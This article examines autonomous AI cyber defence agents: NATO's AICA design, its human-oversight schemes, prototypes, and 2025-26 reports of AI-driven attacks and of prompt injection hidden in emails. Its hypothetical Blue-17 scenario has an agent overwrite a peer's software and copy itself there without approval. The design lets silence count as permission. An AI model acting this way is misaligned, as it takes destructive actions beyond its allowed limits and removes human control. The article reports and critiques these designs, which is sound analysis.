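# Autonomous AI agents for cyber defence: the designs, their human oversight, and why few became working systems

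## What a cyber defence agent is and why designers wanted it to act alone

An autonomous cyber defence agent is software that observes a computer system, decides how to respond to an attack and carries out the response without a person directing each step. Researchers, armed forces and companies have proposed such agents since 2016. Few of the designs became working systems, and the working systems have narrower powers than their designers first described. The field has no agreed definition. In a 2023 report with the Alan Turing Institute, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wrote that, at a minimum, the agents would do some of the work of human defenders, protecting networks, detecting malicious activity and reacting to it, at the speed of digital attacks. The researchers expected operational use to be years away.

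### One intrusion from start to finish

Suppose a criminal group wants the customer records of a mid-sized company. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, divides an attack of this kind into seven stages, and the group goes through them in order. It scans the company's internet-facing machines (reconnaissance) and logs in to an employee's laptop with a leaked password (initial access). It installs a program that restarts whenever the laptop does (foothold), then copies other passwords stored there (credential access). One of these passwords gives the group administrator rights (privilege escalation). The group uses those rights to move to other computers (lateral movement) until it controls the server that manages every account in the company (objective).

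The defenders' work also runs in stages, starting with detection. A monitoring program on the laptop records that some process has read the password store, matches this against a rule and raises an alert. The alert goes to the security operations centre, the team that watches the company's systems and responds to attacks. An analyst there has to judge whether the alert is a false positive, meaning harmless activity that the defence system treats as an attack. It could be, because some backup and administration tools read the same files.

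If the alert looks real, an analyst diagnoses the intrusion. The analyst pulls the login records and works out how the intruder got in, which accounts the intruder holds and which other machines those accounts have accessed. If the analyst misses a second infected computer, the intruder can come back through it after the team has cleaned the first.

Response means changing the defended system, for example by isolating the laptop from the network, disabling the stolen account or blocking an address. The team often has to call someone first, because the infected machine may be the one that takes customers' orders. Recovery comes last and takes longest. Administrators restore machines from clean copies, replace passwords and close the hole that let the intruder in. Software already does most of the detecting in this example, but in the later stages people use software and make the decisions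 themselves.

### Alerting tools, playbooks and agents

An alerting tool stops at the first stage. It tells a person that something looks wrong and changes nothing.

A playbook goes further and sets out in advance a fixed sequence of response actions, triggered by a defined alert. When a workstation shows signs of password theft, a playbook might isolate it, disable the account and open a case for an analyst. Software can run such a sequence in seconds, but it runs the same sequence whatever else is happening on the network. In the example above, it would isolate the laptop and do nothing about the second infected computer.

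An agent receives a goal and a set of permitted actions, and chooses the sequence itself based on what it observes. If an account is stolen, for example, it might look for other machines the account had reached, isolate two of them, see that the malicious traffic continues and try something else. A playbook, which is a set of response steps written in advance, starts to resemble an agent if it has enough branches, but the two are very different to oversee. A manager can read and approve a playbook months before any attack, but nobody can review an agent's plan in advance because the agent composes it during the attack.

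Designers have mostly built such agents in one of two ways. The older is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the network, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many simulated attacks, the training procedure adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to raise the expected total reward. This total is written E[Σ γᵗrₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A designer might subtract one point for every step that a computer is under the attacker's control and five for shutting down a healthy server. These numbers also determine how readily the agent will interrupt the business. CSET found that researchers turned to the method partly because it had produced winning players of Atari games, Go and chess, and partly because free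 "gyms", simulated environments for training, made experiments simple. The agents built for cyber defence so far considered fewer variables than those game players did.

The newer kind is the language-model agent, a large language model connected to tools so that it can investigate and act over many steps. It needs no prior training on simulated attacks. The model drafts a plan, runs a tool, reads the output and decides what to do next. The software around the model, which engineers call a harness, manages its memory and resources. The harness can also determine when a human operator has to step in, as Johnson (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers and defenders can use the same arrangement. A defending agent of this kind has a particular weakness, because an attacker may have written some of the text it relies on.

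Three terms describe the human operator's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action, so the agent proposes isolating a laptop and waits. With a human on the loop, the agent isolates the laptop while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, nobody reviews the action as it happens, though someone may read the record the next morning. An operator watching an agent take forty actions a minute is out of the loop in practice, because there is no time to intervene. The experts whom CSET interviewed wanted operators to be able to redirect or terminate the system. They also wanted it to log its decisions and the reasons for them, because operations might move too fast for people to follow.

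### Four reasons for removing the expert

Designers wanted cyber defence agents to act alone for some mix of four reasons. Attacks move faster than people can respond. Trained analysts are scarce, and most organisations cannot staff a security operations centre day and night. Some systems can be cut off from help. A ship or an armoured vehicle, for example, may lose its radio link just when someone attacks its computers. NATO's researchers had this situation in mind for AICA, their Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent. Finally, there are too many connected devices for people to supervise one by one.

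These reasons justify different degrees of independence. Isolation rules out human approval while the link is down. Scarce staff and large numbers of devices justify asking people for fewer decisions, which a company can do by keeping a person on the loop and requiring approval only for serious cases. Speed rules out approval only where measurements show that the attacker moves faster than an analyst can pick up an alert and answer it.

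The argument that there are too many machines for people to manage is older than cyber defence agents. In 2001 IBM began an initiative called autonomic computing to develop computer systems that manage themselves, because computers were growing more numerous and complex while skilled staff were already short. IBM wanted these systems to configure, repair and optimise themselves and defend against attacks, while human operators set general policies instead of controlling the machines directly.

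### What the evidence on speed supports

The security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", the interval between an intruder's first access and the move to a second machine. The average for criminal intrusions in 2025 was 29 minutes, which CrowdStrike describes as a 65% increase in speed, putting the 2024 average at about 48 minutes. The fastest case took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike sells automated defences and benefits from alarming figures, but even on its figures, whether an agent needs to act alone depends on whether its designer plans for the average case or the fastest. A person who is awake and looking at the right alert can approve the isolation of a laptop within 29 minutes, but not within 27 seconds.

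Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to a second group, which installs ransomware or does other serious damage. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's malware during the initial infection, so the 22 seconds largely reflect an arrangement the criminals made beforehand. The pattern also appeared in only 9% of the 2025 investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Mandiant also found that the median time an intruder spent on a network before discovery rose from 11 days to 14, mainly because of long-term espionage and North Korean IT workers who had taken jobs under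 false pretences. Responding a few minutes faster helps very little against an intruder who has been inside for two weeks, because the failure there is in detection.

These figures don't separate the effect of AI from that of better-organised crime. The evidence on AI itself is more recent. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) dates the first publicly reported large-scale AI-assisted operation to 2025, when groups linked to China used Anthropic's model Claude against foreign governments and critical infrastructure. CrowdStrike counted 89% more AI-enabled attacks in 2025 than in 2024. But in September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates while nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

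That changed within two months. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using agentic offensive frameworks, programs that let a language model operate hacking tools. Developers had written these frameworks for authorised security testing. According to Faisal's summary of the findings in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (2026), such a framework exploits a weakness within minutes of discovering it, tries every credential it finds and uses error messages to correct its failed attempts. It is also noisy, and so easy to detect for now, but the NCSC cautioned that later frameworks may be built for stealth, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

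American agencies soon reported the same thing. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said that the agency had responded to "numerous" incidents in federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure. A spokesperson declined to tell Greig how many federal agencies the attackers had breached (*CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, 2026).

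Johnson reported a case, which a CrowdStrike analyst had described at a conference, in which an attacker asked an AI agent to find a way into a healthcare organisation in Argentina without telling it how to look. After 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw in the way a website passed queries to its database. A skilled human intruder could sometimes work as fast, but using the agent saved the attacker labour, which makes it possible to attack many more organisations at once. The 2026 evidence therefore supports the argument for autonomy based on scarce experts at least as well as the one based on speed.

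The NCSC also found that none of the weaknesses in these attacks was new, which weakens the case for autonomous defence. The attackers used passwords that programmers had left in shared code, default credentials, missing login checks and badly configured services. The NCSC's officials wrote that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything they had seen. Their advice covers more than prompt patching. It includes "zero trust", an approach in which systems check every request for access, even one from inside the network. An attack that fails at the login page needs no response, so an agent's speed would not help. A company with unpatched servers and default passwords would do better to spend its money on fixing them than on buying or building an agent.

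This weakens the speed argument but does not refute it. Organisations have known about most of these weaknesses for years without fixing them, so many preventable attacks will still succeed. Good practice also increasingly depends on speed. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" as AI tools uncover large numbers of hidden flaws in quick succession, The Record reported. The finding also covers only the attacks that the NCSC had seen, which people ran with cheap open models or illegally resold access. Stronger models can do more. A week later the UK's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), on its hardest test network, which has stronger security controls than an earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke through in every completed run without human help.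 The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do, not what the public could get them to do.

When an attacker does get in quickly, CISA and the FBI both want quick containment, but they differ on who should carry it out. CISA advises organisations to designate authorised users to perform containment actions that managers have approved and tested beforehand. Five days after CISA's alert, the FBI went further in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026; "super intelligence" is the US administration's name for AI). It recommended that core containment steps, such as revoking stolen credentials and isolating affected systems, run automatically and be reviewed by security staff afterwards, which takes the human out of the loop for those steps. However, a playbook can perform all of them, so the need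 for speed justifies automation but not software that composes its own plan. Such software is justified only if attacks also vary too much for fixed sequences. CISA's observation that the frameworks pursue a greater variety of attack paths gives some support for this. But the FBI also warned in the same announcement that attackers can hide instructions in emails and other outside data, which a language-model agent reads constantly when it investigates intrusions. It said that an AI tool reading such material must not be able to change system settings without human validation.

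Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that an attacker's software gets a clear signal of success because an exploit either works or fails. Defensive work often gives no such signal. It also takes place on the live systems it is meant to protect, where a bad firewall rule can stop the business just as an intruder could. Chismon concluded, as Martin reported, that a human has to judge each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

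## The NATO design for an agent that defends a military platform

A rule that a person must judge every defensive action works only if the software can reach a person. In 2016 NATO started a research group, IST-152, to plan for military equipment that often cannot reach one. Scientists from 11 countries took part until 2019, and Alexander Kott of the US Army Research Laboratory chaired the group. Its main product was a reference architecture, a general design that names the parts of a system and describes how they connect, without supplying the working code. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2018) sets out this design, which the group last revised in September 2019. NATO countries buy their own equipment, and the group hoped that agents based on one design could work together.

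### A vehicle that is already compromised

The designers limited the problem to a single vehicle, vessel or drone with one or more onboard computers, at least one of which is running malware or suspected of it. They expected that the agent would usually be unable to keep an intruder out, so its work begins after the break-in. By contrast, the machines in contests run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, find and repair flaws in friendly software.

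Kott and colleagues assume a successful break-in, citing a 2018 finding by US government auditors that nearly all the major weapons programmes tested between 2012 and 2017 had vulnerabilities that could make a mission fail. In their main example, malware arrives on maintenance equipment that a technician plugs into a parked vehicle.

They also assume that no person can be counted on to help. The enemy may jam the radio, or the crew may keep radio silence to avoid detection, so analysts at a distant base cannot see what is happening. The crew lacks the skill or time to fight malware during a battle, and a drone has no crew. The agent must therefore be on board the vehicle and able to make its own decisions.

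This argument applied to only some military computers. *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (Theron, Kott and colleagues, 2018) proposed agents for weapons, communications, shipboard automation, and command systems in combat. It left office systems, and command systems in peacetime, to ordinary security operations centres.

The agent has to observe all relevant traffic and be able to influence every computer, sensor and actuator under its protection. It must also hide from malware, which will try to destroy it. These requirements conflict because a program has to call on the operating system to read almost anything on a computer, and malware can intercept the call. Kott and colleagues suggested that an agent in hiding should take readings only when it needs them, but admitted that it might then miss orders from outside.

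### The five functions

Four data stores support the agent's reasoning. The world model describes the agent, the system it defends and the known threats, each in its normal and degraded condition. A second store holds the current state and its history. The world dynamics store contains rules for how one state leads to another and an estimate of each rule's reliability. The goals store holds the rules that define the agent's mission and the limits on its actions, according to Théron and Kott (2019), in *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware*.

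**Sensing and identifying the state.** The sensing function takes in network traffic, system logs, performance measurements and data on the agent's own integrity. It converts them to a common format, removes duplicates and screens out false data that an enemy may have planted. State identification compares the result with stored patterns, separates friendly processes from hostile ones and passes on an estimate of what is wrong. In the designers' maintenance example, the malware starts in the system that steers the vehicle and connects to the one that handles battle information. The agent flags both as suspect, and raises its confidence in that assessment when a file check fails. But the sensors don't detect the malware taking over the radio system, so the agent misses that compromise, and all its later decisions rest on this estimate.

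Detecting attacks without human analysts was known to be difficult. Kott, Thomas and colleagues (2018) noted in *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense*, the report of the group's 2017 workshop in Prague, that tools which look for known signatures miss new attacks. Tools that look for unusual behaviour can catch them, but produce so many false positives that people have to review the alerts. An isolated vehicle has nobody to do that. The architecture partly addresses this by relying on the precisely defined operating limits of most army systems, which make normal behaviour easier to describe. This is plausible for a tank's internal network, but less so for a soldier's phone.

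**Planning and selecting actions.** The agent plans from its estimate of the current state and a repertoire of possible actions, using two functions. The first, fₐ(s), lists the actions feasible in state s. The second, f_w(s, a), lists the states that could follow if the agent takes action a, with their probabilities if possible. Suppose the agent is defending a vehicle in combat and detects a changed system file and an unknown radio transmission. The feasible actions might be to do nothing, shut down one radio or shut down the whole computer system. The agent might predict that shutting down the radio would leave a weapon malfunctioning. It then applies both functions to each predicted state, which produces a tree of plans.

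If the agent plans five steps ahead, with ten feasible actions at each step and three possible outcomes for each action, the tree has 30⁵ branches, or about 24 million. Kott and colleagues accepted that the agent would have to prune the tree but left the method open.

Action selection receives the plans one by one and scores their predicted outcomes against the goals, weighing effectiveness, speed and risk. It removes steps that do not fit the situation, adds precautions and passes on a plan that is ready to run. The choice depends on how urgent the situation is. If the vehicle is parked and the attack is familiar and bound to fail, the agent can plant a fake password file to learn who the attacker is. In combat, it takes one of the first plans it receives, such as restoring the changed file from a backup.

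**Collaborating and negotiating.** An agent that cannot reach a conclusion alone can consult other agents, a command centre or a person. It authenticates the other party, sends only the data that the task requires and returns any agreement to the function that asked for help. A peer can accept a proposal, reject it or make a counterproposal. If one agent warns another that a service on both their computers is malicious, the second may stop the service at once, finish its current plan first, request something in return or ignore the warning.

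**Executing and monitoring actions.** The execution function carries out the finished plan in order, with an administrator's powers over the computer. It can remove programs, scan for malware, check files, set up decoy services and reroute traffic. It monitors whether each action was completed and how it affected the system. If the results are bad, it adjusts the plan, and if it cannot, it turns to other agents or people. The results go back to the sensing and learning functions.

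**Learning.** The agent divides its experience into episodes, which the designers write as Eⱼ = ({aᵢ, eᵢ}, Vⱼ). Here aᵢ is an action, eᵢ is what the agent observed at that point and Vⱼ is the value of the resulting state. In one sample episode, the agent finds an unexpected file and deletes it but still sees traffic to the enemy's control server, and the resulting state has a value of −0.09.

One way to use such records is to look for a precedent. For example, an agent that has just taken actions 13 and 76 and has the goal of reaching a state worth at least 0.75 might find an old episode that began with the same two actions, continued with actions 6 and 52 and ended at 0.83. It would then carry out 6 and 52. Another way is to train a neural network to predict the value of each possible next action. Both methods depend on V, which the designers' sketch calculates by adding up numbers that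 experts give each observation for how strongly it indicates enemy activity. The designers call this calculation "not really workable". The precedent method, as sketched, also compares actions but not observations, so the agent could repeat a plan that had worked in a quite different situation.

An appendix describes a simpler agent, AGENTX, which manages decoy servers and calls for help when an attack needs a stronger response. It has a concrete reward formula:

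R = a × (attacks on decoys ÷ attacks on real servers) + b × (resources freed or used ÷ total resources) + c × (justified calls for help ÷ false calls)

The weights a, b and c set the importance of each term. The formula fails for an agent that has never raised a false alarm, because the last term then divides by zero. The larger problem is that using the formula requires knowing which calls were justified. Researchers know this on a test network because they generated the harmless traffic themselves, but in a real attack the agent would have to find out some other way.

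The designers left open how much an agent should learn during a mission. It could learn nothing, record data for later study, or change its behaviour and even its goals. The last option undermines certification, because the agent changes after testers have approved it.

### One master, equal agents or a team of specialists

In the central version, a master agent evaluates the data and makes the decisions. The client agents on the vehicle's other computers can be simple scripts that send data and carry out commands, or full copies of the master that can replace it. If the clients are only scripts, an attacker can stop the defence by disabling the master.

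In the distributed version, the agents negotiate as equals, without a master. An agent that is cut off from the rest can still protect its own part of the vehicle. But the agents have to maintain communications, agree on what is happening and coordinate their actions while under attack.

In a team of specialists, one agent senses, another plans and another acts. This arrangement breaks easily because if malware disables the planner, the other agents can't turn their observations into a response. The specialists also have to exchange data constantly, and heavy traffic is hard to hide.

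Kott and colleagues recommended none of these versions and said the choice would depend on cost, computing power and the layout of the system. For vehicles, however, they expected the agent to sit at one central point. Military authorities would find it difficult to accredit intelligent behaviour in every subsystem, so the version that best survives an attack was also the least likely to be approved.

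### Twenty-eight seconds

The appendix "Twenty-Eight Seconds in the Life of an AICA" describes an agent called Blue-17, which defends a device on a battlefield network, such as an Android phone. Blue-19 and Blue-23 defend neighbouring devices, Blue-C2 is the command node, and Red-35 is the enemy's malware. The times are invented and show only the order of events. Kott and colleagues took the appendix from a journal article by De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott.

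Red-35 gets onto the device after 0.1 seconds, and Blue-17 does not detect it. At 0.2 seconds the malware starts to work and Blue-17 detects suspicious activity. Almost at once it requests instructions from Blue-C2, in an encrypted message that it splits into small pieces and hides in ordinary traffic. At 3 seconds it has no answer, so it sends a request to Blue-19 and Blue-23. Both receive the request at 5 seconds, but no reply reaches Blue-17.

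Blue-17 spends nearly all of the first 10 seconds on requests for advice, then stops waiting. Two seconds later it blocks or redirects Red-35's communications. Because its diagnosis is uncertain, it isolates the malware in a honeypot, a decoy environment where it can watch what the attacker does.

At 23 seconds a reply arrives from Blue-23 with an invalid digital signature, so Blue-17 rejects it and concludes that Blue-23 may be compromised. At 28 seconds Blue-17 quarantines or destroys Blue-23's software, and 0.3 seconds later it installs a copy of itself as a replacement. The software that hosts agents on Blue-23's device checks Blue-17's credentials and allows this.

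Blue-17 treats the malware more carefully than it treats its peer. It asks twice for a second opinion before acting against Red-35, and then takes a step that still lets it learn more, but it overwrites Blue-23 without asking anyone. The text moves from "may be compromised" to stating that Blue-17 has discovered a compromise, with no new evidence. An invalid signature shows that something is wrong with the message, but not necessarily with Blue-23. The enemy could have forged the message in Blue-23's name, or interference could have damaged it. An enemy who knew how Blue-17 reacts might get it to destroy healthy agents by sending badly signed messages.

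The scenario also conflicts with the main design. Blue-17 destroys software on somebody else's computer, but the design allows destructive actions only on the computer where the agent resides. The design does let an agent copy itself to another friendly computer under "exceptional and well-specified conditions", but the scenario never specifies them. The discussion after the scenario suggests requiring a certain number of other nodes to approve any such transfer. That would prevent a single agent from acting on one bad message, but under heavy jamming the approvals might never arrive.

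### What people control

When the link works, a remote controller can observe the agent, direct it, change its actions and update its software. Kott and colleagues give an example in which the agent finds a suspicious program and asks whether to delete it. If the agent receives an authenticated order, it checks whether it can carry out the order, replies that it will or explains why it cannot, and later reports the result. If it receives no order, it decides for itself whether to delete the program.

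Silence therefore counts as permission. This follows from the group's assumptions, since an agent that waited for an answer under jamming would be useless. But it means that an enemy who jams the radio removes the human from the decision. Learning could have the same effect without jamming. The 28-second scenario comes with a warning that Blue-17 must not learn from experience that asking Blue-C2 is generally pointless.

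The workshop report describes a more detailed scheme, in which the agent tries several decision methods in order. It first looks for a match with patterns it learned before deployment, then tries machine learning on the spot, then asks a human operator. If it has no link to the operator or no time to ask, it instead searches a few moves ahead for an acceptable outcome. If that fails too, it enters a fail-safe state. Because the agent checks known patterns first, a clear match leads it to act without human approval even when the radio works.

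Designers would have to choose the fail-safe behaviour before each mission. Kott and colleagues listed doing nothing, accepting a less certain action, shutting down, returning home and self-destruction, and said that no single choice suits every case. Doing nothing is safe on a parked truck, for example, but could let a drone crash if it is losing control of its engine. Theron and colleagues suggested that an agent under attack might also move to another computer.

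Commanders can also set limits in advance through rules of engagement, which restrict when the agent may delete or quarantine software. One group at the workshop proposed four levels of control for when radio use is restricted. At the first level, the agent would carry out reflex actions that nobody can override. At the second, it would follow a default known to the operator, who could change it if the link allowed. Actions at the third level would have to wait for outside information, such as targeting data from a satellite. At the highest level, an agent that could not handle a task would pass it to another agent or a person. Other participants wanted a human to have the final say on any decision with lethal consequences, or wanted weapons kept physically out of the agent's reach.

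The group knew of an alternative to treating silence as permission, since it described a class of actions that must wait for approval. A commander could put replacing a peer's software in that class and leave isolating the agent's own device out of it. The reference architecture does not divide actions this way.

Finally, the agent must report data that helps a controller judge whether it is still trustworthy. A compromised agent could send false reports, so the designers proposed a security chip that measures the agent's software independently. These chips measured software only when the computer started, so they missed attacks on running programs. Kott and colleagues concluded that the agent would need new techniques for checking its components while they run.

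### Weighing a broken computer against enemy harm

Kott and colleagues acknowledged that the agent might "break" a friendly computer, disable important software or destroy data, and that nobody could guarantee that it would not. They argued that in war this risk must be weighed against the death or destruction that the enemy would cause if the agent did not act.

They gave no formula, but the comparison can be written as one. Let p be the probability that the suspicious activity is a real attack, H the harm if the attack goes ahead, and C the harm that the response does. If the response is sure to stop the attack, acting is better than doing nothing when pH > C. When lives are at stake, H is very large, so even a weak suspicion can justify a response that does serious harm.

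But combat also raises C. Shutting down a radio on a parked vehicle does little harm, while doing so in a firefight may leave the crew without support. The discussion of the 28-second scenario notes that a false positive could block a message that the mission depends on. The argument therefore supports acting on suspicion only for some actions in some situations.

The comparison is different in most civilian networks, because a company can usually reach an analyst, and the alternative to acting at once is acting a few minutes later. Let D be the extra harm that a real attack does during the wait, and suppose that the analyst always judges correctly. The expected harm is p(D + C) if the agent asks and C if it acts at once, so it should act alone only when pD > (1 − p)C. The total harm H does not appear in this condition, so even a ransomware attack that might ruin a company does not justify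 acting without approval if little of the damage happens during the wait.

In *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, Kott (2023) extended the concept to civilian systems such as self-driving cars and industrial robots, and replaced "death or destruction" with "losses". Kott also rejected the assumption that a person would judge correctly, giving the example of a passenger in a self-driving car who grabs the wheel when a pedestrian steps out. The passenger is out of practice and probably does worse than the car. Kott argued that people are at an even greater disadvantage in cyber defence, because events happen too fast and there is too much data for human minds to process. In Kott's view, people should set the agent's goals, choose its training data and test it beforehand, then adjust its limits while it runs, without interfering in individual decisions.

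The analogy is strongest for a car that criminals have taken over at speed. It is weaker for an office network, where approving the isolation of one server is very different from swerving around a pedestrian. It also assumes that the agent is already more competent than the analyst, and Kott offered no measurements to show that such an agent existed. Kott did accept that a remote centre may be more capable than the agent, and called for a clear procedure to hand control back and forth. The NATO argument therefore applies to civilian machines that are cut off or need a response within seconds, but it is not conclusive for a connected company with staff on duty.

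The same move into civilian uses weakened the group's answer to another objection. An agent that can copy itself resembles a "good virus", a program that spreads from computer to computer for a useful purpose. Security researchers had long debated such programs and had rejected them. Kott and colleagues replied that the agent spreads only under explicit conditions and only to authorised, cooperating computers, and that it operates only in military environments, where they said the concerns do not apply. In *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense* (2018), Kott made the second argument more cautiously, applying it only to "most" of the concerns. The 2023 overview, which includes civilian cars, omits that argument.

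The military reply had weaknesses from the start. In his 2018 article, Kott expects an army brigade in a city to operate among perhaps a million connected devices per square kilometre, many of them belonging to civilians. The workshop participants pointed to Stuxnet, malware that was designed for one specific target but spread beyond it. The remaining reply, about explicit conditions, depends on the mechanism that enforces them. The paper containing the 28-second scenario proposes that an agent should delete itself if it finds that it has left its own network, but says that such controls need more research.

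### Parts with no known method

Kott and colleagues ended their document with a table of research challenges for each part of the agent. The condensed version below also lists the methods they mention elsewhere in the document.

| Part of the agent | Methods already available | What remained unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and state identification | Intrusion detection, system logs, file checks | Fitting the analysis into a small, hidden program; predicting future states |
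| Planning and selection | Search trees, rules, game theory | Planning with limited computing power; comparing plans under attack |
| Collaboration | Encryption, standard message formats | Negotiation, covert channels, trust between agents, working with people |
| Execution | Administration and antivirus tools | Controlling a response as it unfolds, with no person involved |
| Learning | Learning from precedents, neural networks | Whether to learn during a mission or afterwards, alone or as a group |
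| World model and dynamics | Public catalogues of attacks and vulnerabilities | A theory and a formal language; whether an isolated agent can learn the rules |
| Goals | Scores for how well a state meets a goal | A language for goals and for departures from them; when to overrule the agent |
| Self-assurance | None named | A definition and a theory |
| Testing and approval | Simulation, test networks | Whether anyone can verify an agent's knowledge; how to declare it fit for service |

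Engineers already had working tools for sensing and execution, but needed to make them smaller, better hidden and more independent. The designers still needed a theory for the world model, the dynamics and the goals. Planning depends on all three, because an agent cannot compare the consequences of its actions without a usable account of how the system changes and what counts as success. Self-assurance, the agent's ability to confirm its own condition, still lacked a definition.

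The designers had not studied how the agent could revise a plan while carrying it out, and the architecture did not specify how agents negotiate, raise an alarm or monitor their own security. Blue-17 needs nearly all of these abilities within half a minute.

The group's members disagreed about how close they were to a working agent. The architecture report concludes that the necessary techniques did not seem far beyond research at the time, and sketches a roadmap for building prototypes. Kott had written in the 2018 article that operating intelligently on a real battlefield was "beyond the current state of AI". Théron and Kott called the specification "very preliminary" and expected no daily military use for 10 to 15 years. The table better supports the less optimistic statements.

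In an appendix, Martin Drašar, a member of the group, considered whether a reinforcement-learning program like those that had mastered Atari games could replace the planning and selection functions, but doubted that the Atari results would transfer to cyber defence. A defender has many more possible actions than a player with a joystick and faces a far stronger opponent, and there was no simulator to train on.

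## Military prototypes built in NATO and the United Kingdom

The NATO group's final document lists unsolved problems and gives a timetable. Kott and colleagues expected three phases of research, lasting eight or nine years in total, to produce a first usable agent, and they proposed a test at the end of each phase.

| Phase | Length | What developers would add | Test at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
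| 1 | About 2 years | Planning from stored knowledge, execution of actions, some resilience under attack, a version for a small device | Compare the agent's plans for repairing a compromised system with those of experienced human defenders |
| 2 | About 3 years | Adaptive learning, a structured world model, handling of conflicting goals | After the malware changes its behaviour, restore acceptable performance within a few attempts at learning |
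| 3 | 3 to 4 years | Collaboration between agents, work with people, stealth, trustworthiness | Agents together resolve a compromise that no single agent could handle |

If work had started at once, the roadmap's first phase would have ended in late 2021, the second in late 2024 and the third in 2027 or 2028. But Kott and colleagues did not assign the work to anyone. They recommended that NATO encourage research in universities and industry, and that its defence agencies ask security vendors about similar products.

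### AICAproto21

An international working group led by Nate Evans of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States spent 2021 building a first prototype, AICAproto21. The developers assembled it from open-source programs. Each ran in a container, which packages a program with everything it needs and keeps it separate from other programs on the machine. This was the quickest way to get something working, and it left room to add parts later.

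In the demonstration, AICAproto21 received an indication of an attack and responded with a defensive action. Its developers had concentrated on the framework that links the parts, so they covered only a narrow range of scenarios. They left knowledge representation and automated reasoning for later, although the architecture depends on both for planning. Without them, the prototype did much the same job as a playbook, so the demonstration showed that the framework ran but not that an agent could plan a defence.

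The developers thought that the container design would scale easily and probably run on many kinds of computer, but they worried that the framework would be hard to connect to varied outside systems in a general way. Firewalls, radios and vehicle computers report events and accept commands in different formats, and an agent that needs a new connector for each of them takes a lot of work to install. They were also concerned about the load on the host, because a drone or weapon with a low-power processor may not be able to run several containers at once. They asked whether writing a single program from scratch would save enough computing power to justify the effort.

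When the roadmap's first phase was due to end, the group had a way to carry out actions but no knowledge-based planning. It had produced no plans that could be compared with a human expert's, and it doubted whether the design would fit on a small device.

### The Cyber Coalition experiment

In November 2022 Argonne brought an AICA prototype to Cyber Coalition, NATO's annual cyber defence exercise in Estonia. *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise* (Blakely, Billings and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest between six teams. Each had to keep computer systems and a simulated power microgrid running at an imaginary military base while trying to disrupt the others. A power cut of more than 10 minutes could take critical systems offline. Three randomly chosen teams had the prototype, and no team knew the scenario or the networks beforehand.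 The researchers measured total system uptime and collected the teams' own reports.

Argonne National Laboratory reported that all six teams, with or without the agent, kept their grids online. Neither Argonne's account nor the paper's abstract gives uptime figures for the two groups. Blakely and colleagues said the prototype's automated responses and its interaction with operators could be improved.

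The agent seems mainly to have advised its users. Argonne describes it as software that collects data, learns about its environment and recommends what to do next. The agent also built a knowledge graph, a map of the relationships between attack patterns, network traffic and target systems, which the researchers could inspect. This was progress on knowledge representation, which AICAproto21 lacked. However, these teams had human experts and working communications, while the NATO group had designed AICA for vehicles that might have neither.

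Six teams are also too few to show whether the agent helped. There are 20 ways to pick three teams out of six, so even if the teams with the agent had taken the top three places, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. Because the teams attacked one another, a strong team without the agent could reduce the uptime of a team that had it. The teams knew whether they had the prototype, so their self-reports may reflect what they expected of it. The experiment was useful for finding faults, but measuring the agent's value would take many more teams or repeated rounds.

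### Agents for Protected Core Networking

Two other NATO research groups worked on agents for a network instead of a single vehicle. Protected Core Networking is a NATO scheme for joining members' military networks. Each nation contributes a segment of a shared transport network, the protected core, and user networks called "coloured clouds" connect to it. *Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents for NATO* (2023) proposes one type of agent for each part. ACD-Core works inside a nation's segment of the core, where it monitors and acts on physical links and data routing. ACD-CC works inside a coloured cloud, on programs and the connections between them.

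Neither type can observe a whole attack. An agent in the core might detect a flood of traffic, for example, while an agent in the cloud could find the program sending it. The design therefore depends on collaboration between agents, which the AICA roadmap had left to its last phase. The groups analysed possible uses and misuses of the agents and planned a virtual laboratory for experiments. In 2023, four years after the AICA roadmap, they were still working out a detailed design and their own roadmap.

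### The British programme

In the United Kingdom, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research agency, funded a broader programme, Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD). Its goal was "Full Auto" cyber defence for military platforms, and it ended in March 2025. The consultancy Frazer-Nash managed Track 1, in which companies and universities developed the agents. The defence company QinetiQ led Track 2, which supplied the test environments and evaluated the agents, so that the developers were not the only ones assessing their own work.

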